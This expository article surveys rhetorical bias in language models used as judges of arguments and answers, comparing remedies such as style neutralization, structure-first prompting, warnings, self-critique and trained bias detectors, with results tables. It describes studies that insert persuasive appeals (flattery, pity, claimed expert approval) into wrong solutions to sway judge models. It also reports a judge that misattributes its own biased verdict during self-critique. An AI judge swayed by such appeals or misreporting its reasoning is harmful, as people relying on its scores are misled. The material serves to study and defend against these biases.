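# Style neutralization and structure-first prompting for language models that judge arguments

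## Argument judges, rhetorical bias and the three remedies

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a request. People use these models to write essays and answer questions, and increasingly to assess existing essays and answers. A language model used to score a text, or to choose the better of two, is called a judge model. It should assess an argument by its reasoning, but the wording can also affect its judgment. A confident tone, a scholarly reference or a rousing phrase can raise the score even when the reasoning is unchanged.

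Three remedies might reduce rhetorical bias in argument judges. Style neutralization rewrites the texts in one plain style, without changing their content, before the judge sees them. Structure-first prompting requires the judge to write out an argument's premises and conclusion before rating it. With separate scoring, the judge gives one score for persuasiveness and another for validity instead of a single overall score.

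The problem persists in recent models. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models pairs of answers to factual questions, one correct and one incorrect, after another model had added invented citations to the incorrect answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer in 78.8% of cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B in 51.0%, which is about chance. In a companion test, where the incorrect answer was phrased assertively and the correct one tentatively, the models chose correctly in 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of cases. Both tests draw on the same collection of questions, so ignorance of the facts cannot explain much of the gap, and the citations probably do. These percentages may not apply to everyday arguments, where the judge often has no known answer to check against.

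### What a judge model receives and returns

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide the judge's prompt into three parts: an instruction I, a question Q and a response R. In single-text scoring, the judge returns a number, y = LLM(I, Q, R). In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two responses and the judge returns a preference between them, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). For an argument judge, Q is the issue in dispute and R is an argument about it. The instruction may include a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives helpfulness, factual accuracy, relevance and clarity as examples. Clarity is partly a matter of style, so a judge given such a rubric is instructed to reward style to some degree.

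Single scores matter most where someone needs an absolute mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling, in which scores guide the training of another model. Pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that it is also used to evaluate new models automatically. Judges also screen research proposals, because laboratories lack the resources to pursue every idea that a model generates. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that rate scientific ideas for this purpose.

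Language models now handle arguments between opposing parties in law. In September 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international centre launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the system summarises the parties' submissions and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can revise before it becomes final. All parties must opt in. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) points out that legal decisions have to respond to arguments from contending sides. Each side has a strong incentive to word its argument as persuasively as it can.

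Scoring texts separately and comparing them directly can give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of responses average scores that differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. When forced to choose, the same models still picked winners, but they often changed their choice when the comparison was repeated. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a better result with a stronger judge, GPT-5. In 3,662 pairs, the judge's separate scores tied although a reference standard preferred one response. Direct comparison produced a choice in 97.9% of these cases and reached 78.5% accuracy. A forced choice may therefore reveal a difference that the scores were too coarse to show, or create one where none exists. With arguments it is often hard to know which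 has happened, because whether one text is better is itself in dispute.

### Validity, soundness, persuasiveness and rhetoric

Suppose a resident writes to the town council:

> Hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street, so the council should not build a cycle lane there.

This is an argument in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. It has a premise (hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street), a conclusion (the council should not build the lane) and an inference from one to the other, which the word "so" signals. By the standard definitions, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

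The Mill Street argument is not valid as it stands. Even if hardly anyone cycles there, it could still be true that the council should build the lane, for instance because people avoid the street for lack of one. The flaw doesn't settle whether the council should build it, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A judge that marks the letter up or down because it agrees or disagrees with the conclusion is grading the conclusion instead of the argument. Ye and colleagues describe a related fault, fallacy oversight, in which a judge attends to the final result and misses errors in the steps. In their example, someone correctly concludes that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 but gives the wrong reason, that it has fewer digits.

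Persuasiveness is how far a text moves an audience towards its conclusion, whether or not the reasoning is good. It depends on the audience as much as on the text, and the Mill Street letter will do better among motorists than at the cycling club. Rhetoric, in the sense needed here, means features of wording, tone and framing that can move a reader without adding a premise or evidence. (The classical art of rhetoric is broader and includes choosing premises that suit the audience.) Here is the same letter with a good deal of it:

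> Who are we fooling? Stand on Mill Street on any grey morning and count the bicycles: you will hardly need your second hand. And into this void the council would pour a cycle lane, a monument in green paint to somebody's daydream! It should not be built.

A writer can revise a plain letter to open with a rhetorical question, describe a scene and mock the other side without changing its premise or conclusion. If a judge gives the plain letter 4 out of 10 and the revised one 8, the extra four points have nothing to do with the reasoning.

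*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how far persuasiveness and argumentative strength differ in practice. In the study, 13 students and nine set-ups of language models debated a question of UK politics under formal rules, in which a side lost when it conceded its opponent's claim or withdrew its own. Crowdworkers then read excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements. The nine model set-ups took the top nine places in the crowd's ranking, but they dropped substantially in the ranking by formal result, where the students were competitive with them.

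A debater that concedes too readily can lose under such rules even with good arguments, so losing does not necessarily mean it reasoned badly. The crowdworkers also agreed only weakly with one another, and the models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) are no longer recent. Still, the study shows that the same debaters can rank differently depending on which of the two measures is used.

### Where each remedy acts

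A neutral rewrite of the ornate letter might run as follows:

> Very few people cycle on Mill Street. Therefore the council should not build a cycle lane there.

Style neutralization changes the judge's input. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, the judge computes y = LLM(I, Q, n(R)), where n is the rewriting. The judge therefore receives neither the green paint nor the daydream, and it cannot recover any meaning that the rewriter left out. Even this short rewrite involves some interpretation. The writer of the ornate letter never states that the empty street is a reason for the conclusion, and the rewriter added the "therefore".

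Structure-first prompting leaves the letter as it is and acts on the judge's intermediate work. Before rating, the judge has to produce something like this:

> Premise: Hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street.
>
> Unstated premise: The council should not build a cycle lane on a street where hardly anyone cycles.
>
> Conclusion: The council should not build a cycle lane on Mill Street.

Teachers of informal logic, the study of reasoning in everyday discussion, have long asked students to do the same thing, which they call standardizing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standardizing an argument means discarding digressions and repetition, restating rhetorical questions as claims, clarifying vague or ambiguous wording, and adding components that the author left unexpressed. A neutral rewrite does much of this too, but standardizing also involves labelling the parts and finding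 the missing premise. This additional work follows a principle of charity, which favors the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible. That often means adding the weakest premise that connects the stated one to the conclusion.

The Mill Street argument is valid once its unstated premise is written out. Its weakness is now in that premise, where a judge can examine it. Anyone who expects a new lane to attract cyclists will reject the premise. However, the ornate letter is still in the prompt when the judge rates the argument, so the rhetoric can still affect the score.

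Separate scoring changes the judge's output. Instead of a single overall 6, a judge might give the ornate letter 8 for persuasiveness and 3 for validity (the numbers are invented). The hope is that rhetoric will then affect only the persuasiveness score, but nothing in the format prevents it from affecting the validity score too.

The validity score also depends on how charitably the judge reads. The conclusion does not follow from the letter as written, so a judge that reads it literally should give a low score. A judge that first supplies the unstated premise should give a 10, because the conclusion then follows. Some logicians add to every argument the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", which makes every argument valid and shifts all doubt to the added premise. A judge that did this and reported only validity would give every argument a 10, so separate scoring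 needs either a rule about unstated premises or another score for whether the premises are acceptable.

The three remedies can be combined. A judge could receive a neutral rewrite of the argument, write out its structure and then return two scores, though testing all three together would not show which ones had helped.

### Style sensitivity and discrimination

To find out whether a remedy works, one needs to know how much style moves the scores. Style sensitivity is the average absolute change in score between two styles of the same content. For n arguments, each in an ornate and a plain version,

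style sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ |score(ornate version) − score(plain version)|

Without the absolute value, a judge that added three points to one ornate text and took three from another would score zero. The measure also assumes that the two versions share the same content. Ye and colleagues, who generate altered versions automatically, ask that an alteration leave the correctness of a response unchanged, preserve its meaning as far as possible, and still be large enough to notice.

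Discrimination is how often the judge gives the higher score to the text with the better reasoning, as a share of all pairs tested. It requires pairs in which the better text is known beforehand. Take a second letter about Mill Street:

> A cycle lane on Mill Street would block fire engines, and the council should not build anything that blocks them. So it should not build the lane.

This example assumes that the lane really would block the fire engines. The fire-engine letter then states everything its argument needs, and few people would dispute its general premise. The letter about bicycles rests on a premise that many would reject. The fire-engine letter therefore has the better reasoning, and a good judge should prefer it regardless of how either letter is written. The table gives invented scores, out of 10, from three imaginary judges.

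| Invented scores | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle letter, plain | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Bicycle letter, ornate | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Fire-engine letter, plain | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fire-engine letter, ornate | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Style sensitivity | 0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The ornate style raises judge B's score by four points for the bicycle letter and three for the fire-engine letter, an average of 3.5. The discrimination test compares each version of the fire-engine letter with each version of the bicycle letter, four pairs in all. Judge B ranks three pairs correctly but fails when the plain fire-engine letter (6) meets the ornate bicycle letter (8). If the test had compared only letters in the same style, judge B would have ranked every pair correctly. Tests of discrimination therefore need pairs in which the rhetoric favours the weaker argument.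 Judge C scores ornate letters slightly higher, but never by enough to reverse a ranking.

Judge A gives every text a 5, so its style sensitivity is zero, the best possible value, but its scores are useless. If a remedy turned judge B into judge A, a researcher who measured only style sensitivity would report a complete success. Milder cases are harder to spot. If judge B halved all its scores, its style sensitivity would fall to 1.75, but every pair would keep its order and discrimination would stay at three out of four. A fall in style sensitivity counts in a remedy's favour only if discrimination holds up or improves.

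Some real judges come close to giving every argument the same score. Ji and colleagues tested OpenReviewer, a language model with additional training for reviewing scientific papers, on research ideas written in several styles. They measured style bias with their own index, which is related to style sensitivity. When OpenReviewer saw only the idea, its index was 0.494, and it preferred a sound idea in plain wording to a poor one in persuasive wording in 61% of pairs. Adding a fixed set of background literature from the idea's field lowered the index to 0.078, but OpenReviewer then preferred the sound idea in none of the pairs, a result Ji and colleagues call score collapse.

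Ties also need a rule, because real judges produce many of them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, two responses received identical scores in 67% of pairs. The table above counts a tie as a failure. If each tie counted as half a point instead, judge A would reach 50%, the same as random guessing. Either rule works, provided the same one applies before and after the remedy.

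Pairwise comparison yields no scores to subtract, so the natural counterpart of style sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the style does. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) calls this the Verdict Switch Rate and also applies it to judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. When the researchers added hedges such as "I'm not sure" to GPT-4's correct answers, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its verdict on 47.4% of them, almost always from correct to incorrect. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct changed its verdict on 4.2%. Both models are old by now, so the figures mainly show how much judges can differ on this measure.

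### When wording is part of the argument

That experiment assumes that a hedge leaves the correctness of an answer untouched. For quiz questions the assumption is reasonable. The first prime number after 50 is 53, however timidly someone says so. Arguments are different, as three further openings for the Mill Street letter show:

> I suspect that hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street.
>
> According to the council's count in April, hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street.
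>
> It is beyond dispute that hardly anyone cycles on Mill Street.

A rewriter instructed to remove hedges, name-dropping and bluster would turn all three into the same sentence. This would change the argument, because removing "I suspect" makes the claim in the letter stronger than the one its author made. A conclusion drawn from a suspicion deserves no more confidence than the suspicion itself.

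The April count is evidence. In an argument from authority, the arguer concludes that a claim is true because an authority on the subject asserts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists critical questions for testing such arguments, including whether the source is credible, whether other experts agree and whether the assertion rests on evidence. A judge cannot ask these questions about a source that the rewriter has deleted. The citations in Yin and colleagues' experiment were fabricated, so a judge was right to disregard them, but a judge of real letters cannot assume that the citations are fabricated or that they are genuine.

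Emotion raises the same difficulty. Appeals to pity can be legitimate in moral and political debate, and a letter about a child hit by a lorry on Mill Street would be both moving and relevant.

"Neutral" therefore needs a definition before rewriting begins. One workable definition is that a neutral rewrite keeps the conclusion, every premise, the author's certainty about each, and any source or evidence offered for them, and drops wording whose removal alters none of these. Under this definition, a rewriter can change "I suspect that" to "probably", keeps the April count with its source, and drops the monument in green paint. "Beyond dispute" is harder to classify because it is mostly swagger but also a claim about the state of the evidence, which should count against the author if it is false. The rewriter's instructions have to settle such cases and treat every text alike, or the rewriting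 will itself favour some arguments over others.

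## Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion or to reason first

Users of a judge model can try to reduce its rhetorical bias without altering the text it reads. They can warn the judge against persuasion, ask for reasons before the verdict, supply a rubric, or ask the judge to reconsider its verdict. These measures take a few sentences of instruction and at most a few extra model calls, and they cannot distort an argument as a careless rewrite can. Style neutralization, structure-first prompting and separate scoring are worth the extra effort only if they work better than these prompts.

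### Persuasive appeals in wrong solutions

Mathematics problems provide a clean test of persuasion because an appeal to the reader doesn't change whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six sets of mathematics problems and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. They then added one of seven kinds of appeal to each solution: claims of majority support, claims of expert approval, claims of agreement with the judge's earlier decisions, flattery, appeals to pity, reminders of the writer's effort, and appeals to the judge's identity. Fourteen judge models, from very small open models to GPT-4o, scored every solution from 0 to 5 with and without the appeal.

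The paper's headline figure, a rise in scores of up to 8%, comes from one combination of judge, appeal and problem set. In that combination, the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on 40 competition questions rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Some small models' scores changed more, and in one case the average score from Llama 3.2 1B rose by more than half. But the appeals lowered the average score GPT-4o gave in 28 of 42 combinations and raised it in the other 14, with changes between −6.5% and +4.2%.

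The falls in score are harder to interpret than the rises. Hwang and colleagues would welcome a judge that detects and penalises manipulation, and since every solution in this test was wrong, a lower score was also more accurate. But style sensitivity includes falls as well as rises, and the same appeal might also have lowered the score of a correct solution, which this test did not check.

The judges also had to give a single overall score for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, and were not allowed to explain it. When the wrong solutions to the competition questions contained no persuasive appeal, GPT-4o gave them an average of 3.06 out of 5 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave them 3.88. This difference between the judges was more than twice as large as the change caused by the strongest appeal.

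Pairwise comparison did not remove the effect. Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, one from set A and one from set B. It chose the solution from set A in 36% of comparisons at first, and in up to 42% once those solutions contained an appeal. Set B's share hardly changed (41% before and 40.5% after, for the appeal with the largest effect). The appeals seem to have turned more ties than losses into wins for set A.

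### Warning the judge

Hwang and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt telling Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The instruction reduced the effect of some appeals, including pity and claims about the judge's earlier decisions, but it did not work against reminders of effort or appeals to the judge's identity. They tested it only with this judge and on one of the six problem sets. The seven appeals had raised the judge's average score on that set by just 0.1% to 1.8%, at most 0.06 points out of 5, so there was little effect to reduce.

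Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, also found little benefit from warning the judge. They gave Llama 3.1 70B multiple-choice science questions in which GPT-4o had rewritten the correct option in a gloomy tone and the wrong options in a cheerful one. The judge chose correctly 86.1% of the time without a warning and 85.6% with one. In another test, they added a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers, and the warning raised accuracy only from 65.6% to 66.4%.

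Newer judges seem to respond better, at least to a detailed warning. In the test with invented citations, Yin and colleagues told the judges that references and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that an answer in casual language may still be right. Accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, by 11.6 for gpt-oss-120b and by 23.8 for Gemma 4 26B A4B. Both the models and the warnings differ from those in the earlier tests, so either could explain the better response.

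These gains may overstate how well the warning works. Only the incorrect answers had citations, so a judge that distrusted all citations would have scored 100%, and the test cannot distinguish that judge from one that weighs citations properly. The warning even told the judge to ignore whether an answer had references. A judge following that instruction would also disregard genuine evidence, such as the council's count of cyclists on Mill Street.

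### Why reasoning first can help or harm

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the judge to write out its reasoning before it answers. When Hwang and colleagues tried it with Qwen 2.5 14B, on the same problems they had used to test the warning, it tended to increase the effect of the appeals. The persuasive language often reappeared in the judge's own justification. A language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, including its own output. If a judge of the ornate Mill Street letter begins by noting that the street is strikingly empty, its score will depend on that sentence as well as on the letter.

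*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports the opposite result for formatting. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could answer A, B or tie. The right verdict was always a tie because the content was the same. Soumik measured style bias as the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, so a judge that always chose markdown would score 1.

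Without any remedy, the style bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered it to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, so most of their bias remained. Opposite preferences cancel out in this index, so a score of 0 does not show that a judge recognised the ties.

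Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not necessarily a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 97% of the same pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 for 83%. Two people are a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that these models overvalue markdown.

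Reasoning first may have had opposite effects on the influence of formatting and persuasion because formatting, such as a heading or a bullet point, makes no claim. A judge that has to list what each answer says will produce the same list for two answers that differ only in formatting. But a statement that an expert approved the solution is a claim, and the judge can copy it into its reasons. If this is right, reasoning first reduces the influence of features that nobody would offer as a reason and increases the influence of features that sound like reasons.

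Soumik's results on length fit this explanation, since a judge can easily write down "more detailed" as a reason even when the detail is padding. In another 50 pairs, the longer answer was meant to add words and detail but no new facts. On an index like the one for markdown, GPT-4o went from almost no preference (−0.04) to favoring the longer answer (+0.26) when it had to reason first. Claude Sonnet 4 moved from −0.12 to +0.06.

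The explanation is still a conjecture, because the two experiments differ in other ways. Hwang and colleagues tested a much weaker judge, which returned only a number unless they asked for reasoning, whereas Soumik's judges gave some reasoning with their verdicts even without the remedy. But the explanation suggests that the kind of reasoning matters as well as the amount, so structure-first prompting, which requires a list of premises, needs separate tests.

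### Rubrics, combined prompts and agreement with people

Soumik also checked how well the judges' verdicts matched reference labels from two existing datasets. The 400 comparisons from MT-Bench are between chatbot answers and are labelled with human preferences, including ties. In the 200 comparisons from LLMBar, one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. LLMBar is closer to a test of discrimination as defined earlier, although its texts are responses to instructions rather than arguments.

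Soumik tried a rubric as well as chain-of-thought prompting. With the rubric, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gave a verdict that did not have to follow from those scores. Soumik also combined the rubric and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, ran it with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed.

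| Agreement with labels, % | Judge | No remedy | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| LLMBar | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
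| LLMBar | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| LLMBar | GPT-4o | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| LLMBar | Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| LLMBar | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

The rubric alone changed little, except that Llama 3.3 70B's score on LLMBar fell by eight points. Reasoning first never lowered agreement, but only Claude Sonnet 4 gained much from it. Some of that gain may come from returning fewer ties. On MT-Bench, Claude returned 98 ties without a remedy and 14 when it reasoned first. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so if Claude's ties fell similarly there, even random guesses in their place would have raised its score.

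The combined strategy gave the best results on MT-Bench for three judges and some of the worst on LLMBar. Its rule of turning disagreements into ties probably explains much of this. People had labelled 24% of the MT-Bench comparisons as ties, so the rule was often right there, but on LLMBar it discarded correct verdicts. The strategy also did little to reduce style bias, which fell only to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B, and rose to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench was highest under this strategy, even though the prompt slightly increased its preference for markdown, so agreement with people is a poor substitute for measuring style sensitivity directly.

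Some of these improvements could be due to chance. Soumik tested four strategies on five judges; the fourth strategy simply swaps the order of the answers. That makes 20 comparisons with the baseline on MT-Bench. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one of them would look significant even if no strategy worked. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the strategy makes no difference.) The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

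According to the paper's abstract, three results remain statistically significant, but two passages in the body put the number at two. The discrepancy concerns Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning first and seems to come from the use of two statistical tests. This result is third in order and needs a p-value below about 0.0028. A regression on the verdicts from all the strategies gives 0.0009, which is low enough, but McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the remedy changed whether the verdict was correct, gives 0.004, which is too high. The gains from the combined strategy for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant either way. None of these tests covers the fall in style bias.

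McNemar's test also uses the number of correct verdicts that each remedy makes wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench, reasoning first corrected 62 verdicts and made 33 correct ones wrong. The combined strategy corrected 69 and made 23 wrong.

### A second look at the verdict

Other methods let the judge decide first and then ask it to reconsider. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model, called a reasoning-based bias detector, to review verdicts. The detector receives the question, the options, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It writes an analysis that ends in yes or no, depending on whether it finds the verdict biased. If it does, the judge reads the analysis and decides again, and this can repeat up to a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise, the verdict stands.

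To obtain training examples, Yang and colleagues ran judges on an ordinary version of each item and a version altered to trigger a bias. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the altered one. Another model wrote analyses of the verdicts, and they used the roughly 1,670 analyses that reached the right answer as training examples.

The researchers tested the detector with eight judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Llama 3.1 models. An 8-billion-parameter version of the detector raised accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points on the science questions with cheerful wrong options, and by 9.9 points when a note claimed that a majority supported the worse answer. The average gain was 37.2 points on a test of length, but that test compared a correct answer that was only a number with a wrong answer that was a full worked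 solution, a more extreme contrast than most judges would encounter. The detector's written analysis helped more than its yes-or-no answer. On the length test, GPT-4o scored 71.6% without the detector, 76.4% with only the yes-or-no answer, and 91.2% with the full analysis.

The detector also raises false alarms. On a test set in which half the verdicts were biased, it caught 78% of the biased verdicts, and 84.4% of its alarms were correct. Biased verdicts are usually rarer, averaging 15% on the science questions, where the same error rates would make about half the alarms false. A false alarm does harm only if the judge abandons a correct verdict, and comparing accuracy before and after the second look shows only the net effect. With the smallest detector, accuracy on the science questions fell for five of the eight judges, by up to 3.1 points.

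Yin and colleagues had each judge criticise its own verdict instead of using a separate detector. The judge analyses whether a named bias influenced the verdict, with instructions to answer no if unsure, and then decides again given the analysis. This improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases. The table gives the results for the three biases closest to style, along with those for a warning and for Yang and colleagues' detector.

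| Correct choices, % | Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Invented citations | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Emotional tone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 87.6 |
| Emotional tone | gpt-oss-120b | 86.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 88.2 |
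| Emotional tone | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 88.6 |

Self-critique improved accuracy in every row. The trained detector lowered accuracy for all three judges on formatting bias, which was absent from its training examples, and the warning also lowered it slightly. The warning was the most effective method against invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose wrongly in 106 of 500 pairs. Self-critique corrected 28 of these errors and introduced none. The warning corrected 62 and, since the net gain was 59, must have introduced three. A rewriter that removes invented citations would have to raise this judge's accuracy above 90.6% to beat the one-paragraph warning.

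In one example of self-critique failing, the judge compared two answers to a question about what link Wakefield's Lancet paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer hesitantly denied any link between vaccination and autism, while the incorrect one stated that the paper had documented a link. The judge chose the incorrect answer. In its critique, it wrote that the paper was fraudulent but concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the chosen answer addressed the question more directly. Self-critique prompts the judge to check whether bias caused its verdict, and the judge can attribute a wrong verdict to something else. The problem does not seem to be that the judge favors its own verdict. When Yin and colleagues told Claude that the verdict came from another model, accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points on any of the seven biases.

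The judge in this example could recall that the paper was fraudulent. A judge of everyday arguments often has no such fact to recall, so reconsidering could help it less than these figures suggest.

The judge would also seldom know in advance which kind of rhetoric to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 only whether any systematic bias had influenced its verdict, its accuracy on invented citations was 80.8%, compared with 84.4% when the prompt named the bias. Accuracy was also 84.4% when the prompt defined all seven biases without saying which one applied. A general checklist may therefore work about as well as a specific question, as long as it includes the kind of rhetoric used in the text.

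## Legal judges: persuasion by content and persuasion by form

Most of the experiments so far added rhetoric to answers that researchers knew to be right or wrong, so a better reason could not explain a change in the verdict. In a real dispute, the two sides differ in their reasons as well as their wording. A judge model that sides with the better advocate may have recognised the better reason, as a judge should. Style neutralization can remove only the influence of wording, so its possible benefit depends on how large that influence is.

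Legal cases are useful here because two parties argue for opposite outcomes from the same facts. Suttle and Lillis took 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They measured how much the advocates' skill affected the verdicts of 20 model judges, each a model with a particular reasoning setting.

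### How far a better advocate sways the judge

The advocates were also language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis chose them because preliminary studies suggested that some were much more persuasive than others. Each was told to stay honest and faithful to the facts, and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The judge received the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. It had to think step by step before naming the winner, so the results already include any effect of that reasoning.

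Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to the parties at random. Over many trials, each advocate gets the stronger side of a case about as often as its opponent does, and a judge that ignored the arguments would let each win about half the time. For two advocates that meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of the trials,

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200 = 0.25, the distance between a 75% win rate and an even split. The maximum is 0.5. Four advocates form six pairs, and overall persuadability is the sum of the six differences in wins divided by twice the total number of trials. If one pair splits 75–25 and the other five split 60–40, it is (50 + 5 × 20)/1,200 = 0.125.

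In 24,000 trials, overall persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the judges. Chance inflates these figures somewhat, since a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 with about 100 trials per pair. Even so, the effect was statistically significant for every judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether human judges would do better, because testing this would require experiments on them.

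A low persuadability score can mean that a judge forms its own view, or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the cases without any arguments, then again with a single argument for the side it had rejected. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest overall persuadability, yet it changed its verdict in 82% of these one-sided trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning budgets, changed its verdict in 7%. When given both sides' arguments, the small model seems to have found both convincing and chosen almost at random. It resembles the imaginary judge A, whose perfect style sensitivity hid its inability to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

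### Two tests of content against form

An advocate can win by raising a point its opponent missed, or by making the same point more convincingly. Suttle and Lillis call the first "content" and the second "form". If stronger advocates win because they think of better points, giving every advocate the best points should narrow the gap between stronger and weaker advocates. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had each advocate write one set of arguments from the facts alone and another after reading a summary of the arguments in the real case.

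The summary hardly narrowed the gap. Overall persuadability was lower with the summary for about two-thirds of the judge set-ups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap between any two advocates shrank for ten set-ups, grew for nine and stayed the same for one.

In a more sensitive version of the test, an advocate argued against a copy of itself, and only one copy had the summary. This removes differences in ability between the advocates. The table shows how often the copy with the summary won.

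| Wins for the informed version, % | GPT-4o as advocate | GPT-5.1 as advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-chat as judge | 68.0 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 60.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 58.8 | 54.4 |

The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, although only the result for GPT-4o before DeepSeek-chat was significant on its own (p = 0.0005). If the summary made no difference, each match-up would be a coin toss, and the probability of eight wins out of eight would be (1/2)⁸, or 0.0039. That calculation assumes the match-ups are independent, but they probably are not, because the same two advocates appear before all four judges, and an unusually good set of informed arguments could win before each of them. The consistent direction is therefore still some evidence that the summary made a difference, but weaker evidence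 than the p-value of 0.0039 suggests.

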